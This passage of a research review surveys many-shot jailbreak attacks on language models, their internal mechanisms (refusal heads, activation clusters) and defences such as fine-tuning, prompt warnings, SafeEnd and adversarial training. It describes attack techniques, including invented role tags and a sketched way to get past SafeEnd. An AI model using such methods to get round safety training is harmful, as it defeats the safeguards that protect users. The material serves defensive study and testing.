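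After fine-tuning, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. The researchers scored each input by its distance from the average unsafe activation minus its distance from the average safe one, so a positive score means the input is closer to the safe cluster. Fine-tuning also changed the MLP weights in a way that strongly affected unsafe inputs but hardly affected safe ones.

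Successful jailbreaks, particularly the stronger ones, produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, and the weight change from safety training barely affected these activations. The models then processed the attacked inputs as if they were safe. Jain and colleagues also found separate clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, but their main evidence about jailbreaks comes from the artificial language, and none of the attacks was many-shot.

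The artificial setup makes this outcome more likely. One kind of attack mixed safe and unsafe material in the same input, so we would expect activations partway between the two clusters. Another used task symbols that had never appeared in safety fine-tuning, and the model had no other way to learn that they were unsafe. A language model's pretraining data, by contrast, includes many texts about bombs and fraud, so the model may recognise harm even where its safety training doesn't produce a refusal.

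Yin and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts, including many-shot ones, and kept those that succeeded where the plain request had failed. This left 378 pairs of prompts for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction.

In Llama 3, the attacks reduced the contribution of 21 heads, most of them in the first four layers. Another 17 heads, in the middle layers, contributed more under attack than they did for the plain request. Llama 2 had 20 heads of the first kind and 19 of the second. To test whether the early heads matter, the researchers pushed their outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests. With eight heads changed, Llama 3 complied with 95% of the requests and Llama 2 with 82%. When the researchers changed 21 randomly chosen heads in Llama 3 instead,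 it complied with only 4%.

So weakening a few early heads is enough to prevent refusals. In a preliminary test on Llama 3 70B, it took weakening about 40 heads to reach a similar rate, so the larger model's refusals seem to depend on more of them. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

The evidence that some signal of harm survives the attack is more mixed. During attacks, the average strength of the refusal signal in later layers was 72% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2. But this average ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it.

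A detector built from the same kind of activations gives better evidence. It uses heads that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers compared its judgements with the model's own refusals using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On SALAD-Bench, a large set of attacks, the detector scored 0.976 with Gemma 2B's activations, while the model's refusals scored 0.270, so the activations contained information that the model's behaviour did not reflect. With Llama 2 7B, however, the detector did slightly worse than the model's refusals on two of the three attack datasets.

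It is less clear what the detector responds to. Yin and colleagues traced the heads' activity back to individual tokens and found that the stronger response of the middle-layer heads came mainly from the wording of the attack. The tokens of the harmful request had similar, small effects on both groups of heads. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising attack-like text. In one role-play attack, however, the words naming the forbidden request raised the detector's score in all three models the researchers examined.

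The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Jain's group compared whole activations while Yin's group looked at particular components. Suppose the average harmful activation is (10, 4), the average harmless one is (0, 0), and an attacked request gives (2, 3). The request is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 from the harmless average and √(8² + 1²) = 8.1 from the harmful one. By Jain's measure it belongs with the harmless inputs, yet its second number is still three quarters of the harmful average. Chen's drift also fits this explanation, since a question could cross into the harmless region of a two-dimensional plot while other components stayed near their harmful values.

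Yin and colleagues pooled many-shot attacks with other attacks, so it is still unknown whether the same heads weaken when a prompt contains dozens of harmful examples. Such prompts are also harder to measure, because a strong signal at the last token could come from the examples even if the model no longer detected any harm in the final request. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the examples the same, replacing the final request with a harmless one, and measuring how much of the signal disappears.

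## Can models be defended without losing in-context learning?

Hundreds of compliant answers in a prompt help an attacker for the same reason fifty labelled reviews help an ordinary user: the model infers a pattern from the examples and continues it. Anil and colleagues warn that if the attack and harmless in-context learning rely on the same circuits, blocking the attack may also damage the harmless learning. A developer could shorten the context window instead, but then the model couldn't handle long documents.

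Gemini copied reckless advice when the prompt presented it as an assistant's replies, but not when the same text appeared as documents. If presentation makes this difference, training might teach a model to ignore forged dialogues and still learn from a user's examples. A successful defence would keep harmful answers unlikely as prompts get longer, without making harmless examples less useful.

### Training on short attacks

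Anil and colleagues began with ordinary safety training. On a log-log plot of NLL against shots, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept for harmful answers but did not reduce the slope. (One of the paper's captions describes the intercept as falling, while the text describes it as rising. The text matches the plots, because training makes a harmful answer less probable and so raises its NLL.)

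Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme in general, which would raise the NLL of any unusual answer. To check whether this explained the rise, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that evens out or sharpens the output probabilities. The best temperature undid only a small part of the rise, so most of it had another cause.

They then trained on the attack itself. The supervised data contained prompts with 1 to 10 examples, covering every combination of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions. The target answer was always harmless. After up to a billion tokens of this training, they tested prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept had risen again, but the slope was largely unchanged. Training a smaller Claude 2.0 model with reinforcement learning on attacks of up to 10 examples gave the same result.

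A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but an attacker can lower it again by combining the examples with another jailbreak. Anil and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence has to reduce the slope or raise the curve's floor, but their training didn't change the floor much either.

After the supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt also no longer made a harmless answer more likely. This may be because the model had already learned to give such answers without examples, leaving little for the examples to add, rather than because it had lost in-context learning. The test prompts contained only the kinds of questions and answers used in training, so they can't show whether the model could still learn an unrelated task from its prompt.

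### A flatter slope in a smaller model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can flatten the slope after all. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, number-sequence puzzles and two kinds of attack. In one, a fake assistant answers harmful questions, and in the other it insults the user. The attacks contained 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults, and each ended with a refusal or a polite answer for the model to learn.

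Half of the training attacks used the model's standard role tags, which mark who is speaking, and the other half used invented tags inside the user's message. A company that hosts a model can strip the standard tags from user input, so an attacker would have to invent replacements.

The researchers tested attacks of up to 48 examples, some with harmful requests from two collections they had not used in training. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's answer appropriate after the longest attack that fitted, which was 28 examples for the third collection.

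| Attack | Untuned, standard tags | Untuned, invented tags | Tuned, standard tags | Tuned, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training collection | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

With standard tags, tuning nearly eliminated the attack. With invented tags, the untuned model already resisted the harmful requests, so tuning could improve only the results for insults.

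The slopes were slightly less favourable. For the tuned model with standard tags, three of the four were between 0.001 and 0.010, so additional examples made the bad answer no more likely. But for harmful requests from the training collection, the slope was still −0.011, so more examples did make it more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on this collection would begin at about 256 examples. They considered that too long for the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. Yet Chen and colleagues later tested the same model with 256 examples, and the original attack on Claude 2.0 used that many too. On this collection, the tuning may therefore have increased the number of examples the attack needs without preventing it.

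### Why the two studies might disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Examples per attack in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Longest attack in the NLL tests | 30 examples | 48 examples |
| Amount of training | Up to about a billion tokens (supervised) | About 4,000 prompts |
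| Measure | NLL of the whole answer | Average NLL per token |

Attack length is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as any in their training data, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the range they had trained on. A model might learn to resist attacks of familiar lengths but not longer ones.

Ackerman and Panickssery instead credit the invented tags in their training data. They say the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without such examples. They also suspect that Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to parse unfamiliar tags. That would explain why invented tags protected it, while similar changes appeared to make the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective.

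The choice of measure probably matters less. Dividing an answer's NLL by a fixed number of tokens moves the line on a log-log plot up or down without changing its slope. It could affect the slope only by changing the relative weight of long and short answers in the average.

No experiment has isolated any of these explanations. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that training on short attacks can protect against long ones. This might seem to favour one of the explanations, but the paper's theory concerns an attacker who makes limited changes to examples in the prompt, not one who writes hundreds of harmful dialogues.

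### What the tuned model could still learn

To test whether in-context learning still worked after tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples. The tuned and untuned models performed almost identically.

This is useful evidence, but the task is a favourable one. The fine-tuning data included number-sequence puzzles to preserve this kind of ability. The parity rule also contradicts nothing the model had learned, whereas an attack is meant to make it abandon trained behaviour. A model fine-tuned to discount any examples that conflict with its training would still pass the parity test, but it might not label a glowing film review "negative" after fifty examples with swapped labels. Running a swapped-label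 test before and after the fine-tuning would detect that loss.

The tuned model mostly kept its other abilities. It refused fewer harmless requests than the untuned model, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. In long, ordinary conversations, though, GPT-4 preferred the untuned model's answer 53% of the time and the tuned model's 18%. The tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think that more varied conversations in the training data would fix this.

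The trade-off is clearer in their failed attempts than in the successful one. They tried adding vectors to the activations to mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. Every setting was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context processing. Fine-tuning the model with these vectors in place didn't reliably work better than fine-tuning alone.

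### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt without changing the weights. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0. One put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack, and the other put a written warning before the attack and a shorter reminder after it. When the attack contained 205 harmful examples, the refusals reduced its success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings reduced it to 2%.

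If each of the 20 refusals cancelled one of the 205 harmful examples, 185 would remain, and under a power law these would be only slightly less effective than 205. A developer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

The comparison doesn't show that warnings work better than refusals, because the two also differed in position, and only the warnings included text after the attack. The researchers did not test how the warnings affect harmless requests and left this for future work.

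The result may not carry over to other models either. *PANDAS* (2025), which is mainly about strengthening many-shot attacks, found that a similar written reminder became less effective on Llama 3.1 8B as the number of examples grew. On Claude 2.0, the warnings kept working at every length tested.

### One refusal after the question

Chen and colleagues' method, SafeEnd, always adds the same exchange to the end of the prompt, after the attacker's question. In this exchange, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses. SafeEnd requires no training and no access to the model's weights.

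| Model | Many-shot success, no defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

These figures are for HarmBench requests. The two conversational attacks, which had worked far more often against GPT-4o, fell to a 0% success rate on all four models. In a separate test on Llama, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the defence didn't weaken as attacks grew from 32 to 256 examples.

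The measured side effects were small. Across seven benchmarks and four models, no score fell by more than 0.7 points. Wrongful refusals rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three of four tests and from 1.6% to 3.2% in the fourth. By comparison, a training-based defence called MUSE raised Llama's wrongful refusals from 9% to 28% on one of those tests.

Two of the benchmarks use long prompts. One of them, LongBench v2, includes some questions that require learning from many examples, but Chen and colleagues report only its overall score, which could hide a loss on those questions. This matters because SafeEnd adds its refusal to harmless prompts too, in the most influential position. In the film-review classifier, the refusal would come after the fifty labelled reviews and the review to be classified, and it might make the model less likely to answer with a label.

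### Why the position matters

Chen and colleagues put the same refusal at different points in an attack prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. At the start, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 63.5% to 58.0%. In the middle it reduced the rate to 42.5%, and at the end to 4.2%. Position therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect.

This doesn't fit their explanation well. They describe the harmful examples and the refusal as opposing training updates whose effects add up, and argue that a refusal produces an unusually strong update. But a sum doesn't depend on order, so the refusal should help about as much at the start. They also say the correction happens in the activations for the attacker's question. In these models each position can attend only to earlier text, so a refusal after the question cannot change those activations. It can affect only later positions, including the one where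 the answer begins.

A simpler explanation is that recent examples influence the model more. When Kossen and colleagues switched the labelling rule halfway through a prompt, models favoured the later rule. A prompt that opens with refusals and continues with 205 compliant answers ends with the assistant complying, whereas SafeEnd ends with it refusing again. The model might also just copy the last answer in the prompt.

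The model could even be refusing the added question about security checks instead of the attacker's, and an automatic classifier would count that as a success. The benchmark scores suggest this doesn't happen with ordinary questions, since answering the wrong question would have lowered the mathematics score, but it could still happen with harmful ones. Adding a harmless exchange of the same length instead would show how much of the benefit comes from the refusal and how much from interrupting the pattern.

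### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to respond well to them. Searching through possible texts is slow, so continuous adversarial training makes small changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Gradient methods can quickly find the most damaging change within a chosen radius ε.

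It isn't obvious why practice against altered vectors should help against attacks made of real words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study the question in a linear transformer that learns regression rules from examples, like the one von Oswald and colleagues analysed. The prompt contains N examples, and the attacker may shift the inputs of the last M by up to a distance ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

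c₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the σ values are the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, training with a larger ε lowers the bound. The bound is also lower when no σ value is too large or too small.

The theory doesn't promise that the model will keep learning from its examples. Fu and Wang also derive a formula for the trained model's predictions. In the simplest case, with one-number inputs of variance 1, an embedding that leaves them unchanged and many examples of the rule y = 2x, the formula reduces to

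prediction = 2x / (1 + ε²)

For x = 3, the model predicts 6 when ε = 0, 3 when ε = 1 and 0.6 when ε = 3. As ε grows, the model becomes harder to mislead, partly because it relies less on its examples. The mathematics of this small model therefore includes a trade-off between robustness and in-context learning. A model that always answered 0 would be immune to the attack, and its constant error would fit within c₂.

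### Results on language models

Fu and Wang tested six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also tried adding a penalty for uneven singular values to continuous adversarial training, which their bound suggests should help. The table gives results for four of the models before training, after continuous adversarial training, and after training with the penalty, in that order. The attack adds an optimised string to a harmful request. Answer quality is the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

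| Model | Attack success | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% → 16.4% | 76.9% → 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% → 7.6% | 91.0% → 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% → 2.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% → 16.8% | 91.1% → 77.1% → 74.1% |

The training clearly made these attacks less successful, but it often made the models' answers much worse. Mistral's win rate fell from nine comparisons in ten to fewer than two. The penalty reversed some of that decline for Vicuna and Mistral, but made Llama's answers worse.

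Fu and Wang credit the penalty with a better balance between safety and usefulness. However, the version with the penalty also gave the adversarial part of training a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could preserve answer quality by itself. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. The main experiments kept the radius ε at 0.05, so they don't test the prediction that a larger radius gives more protection.

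None of the six attacks was many-shot, and the evaluation did not test learning from examples. The drop in answer quality doesn't measure that ability, since a model may write worse answers and still infer a rule from its prompt, or fail to infer one while its answers stay good.

### How demanding were the tests?

The defences faced attacks of very different lengths, and most of the studies left out at least one of the costs that matter here:

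| Defence | Longest many-shot attack | Wrongful refusals | Learning from harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, Anil and colleagues | 30 examples | Not reported | No unrelated task |
| Fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery | 48 examples | Fewer than before | Parity task unchanged |
| Warnings before and after | 205 examples | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeEnd | 256 examples | Slightly more | No separate result |
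| Continuous adversarial training | None | Not reported separately | Not tested |

An attacker who knows about a defence can also adapt the attack to it. Ackerman and Panickssery allowed for this by replacing the stripped role tags with invented ones, but they did not search for attacks that would defeat the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues included an attack that adapts to the model's replies, which is a harder test than a fixed prompt. But that attack wasn't designed around SafeEnd, which always adds the same exchange. An attacker who knew the wording could tell the model to treat that exchange as a quotation and answer the question before it. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive adversaries. Until someone runs them, the 4% success rate applies only to attackers who don't know that SafeEnd adds a refusal.
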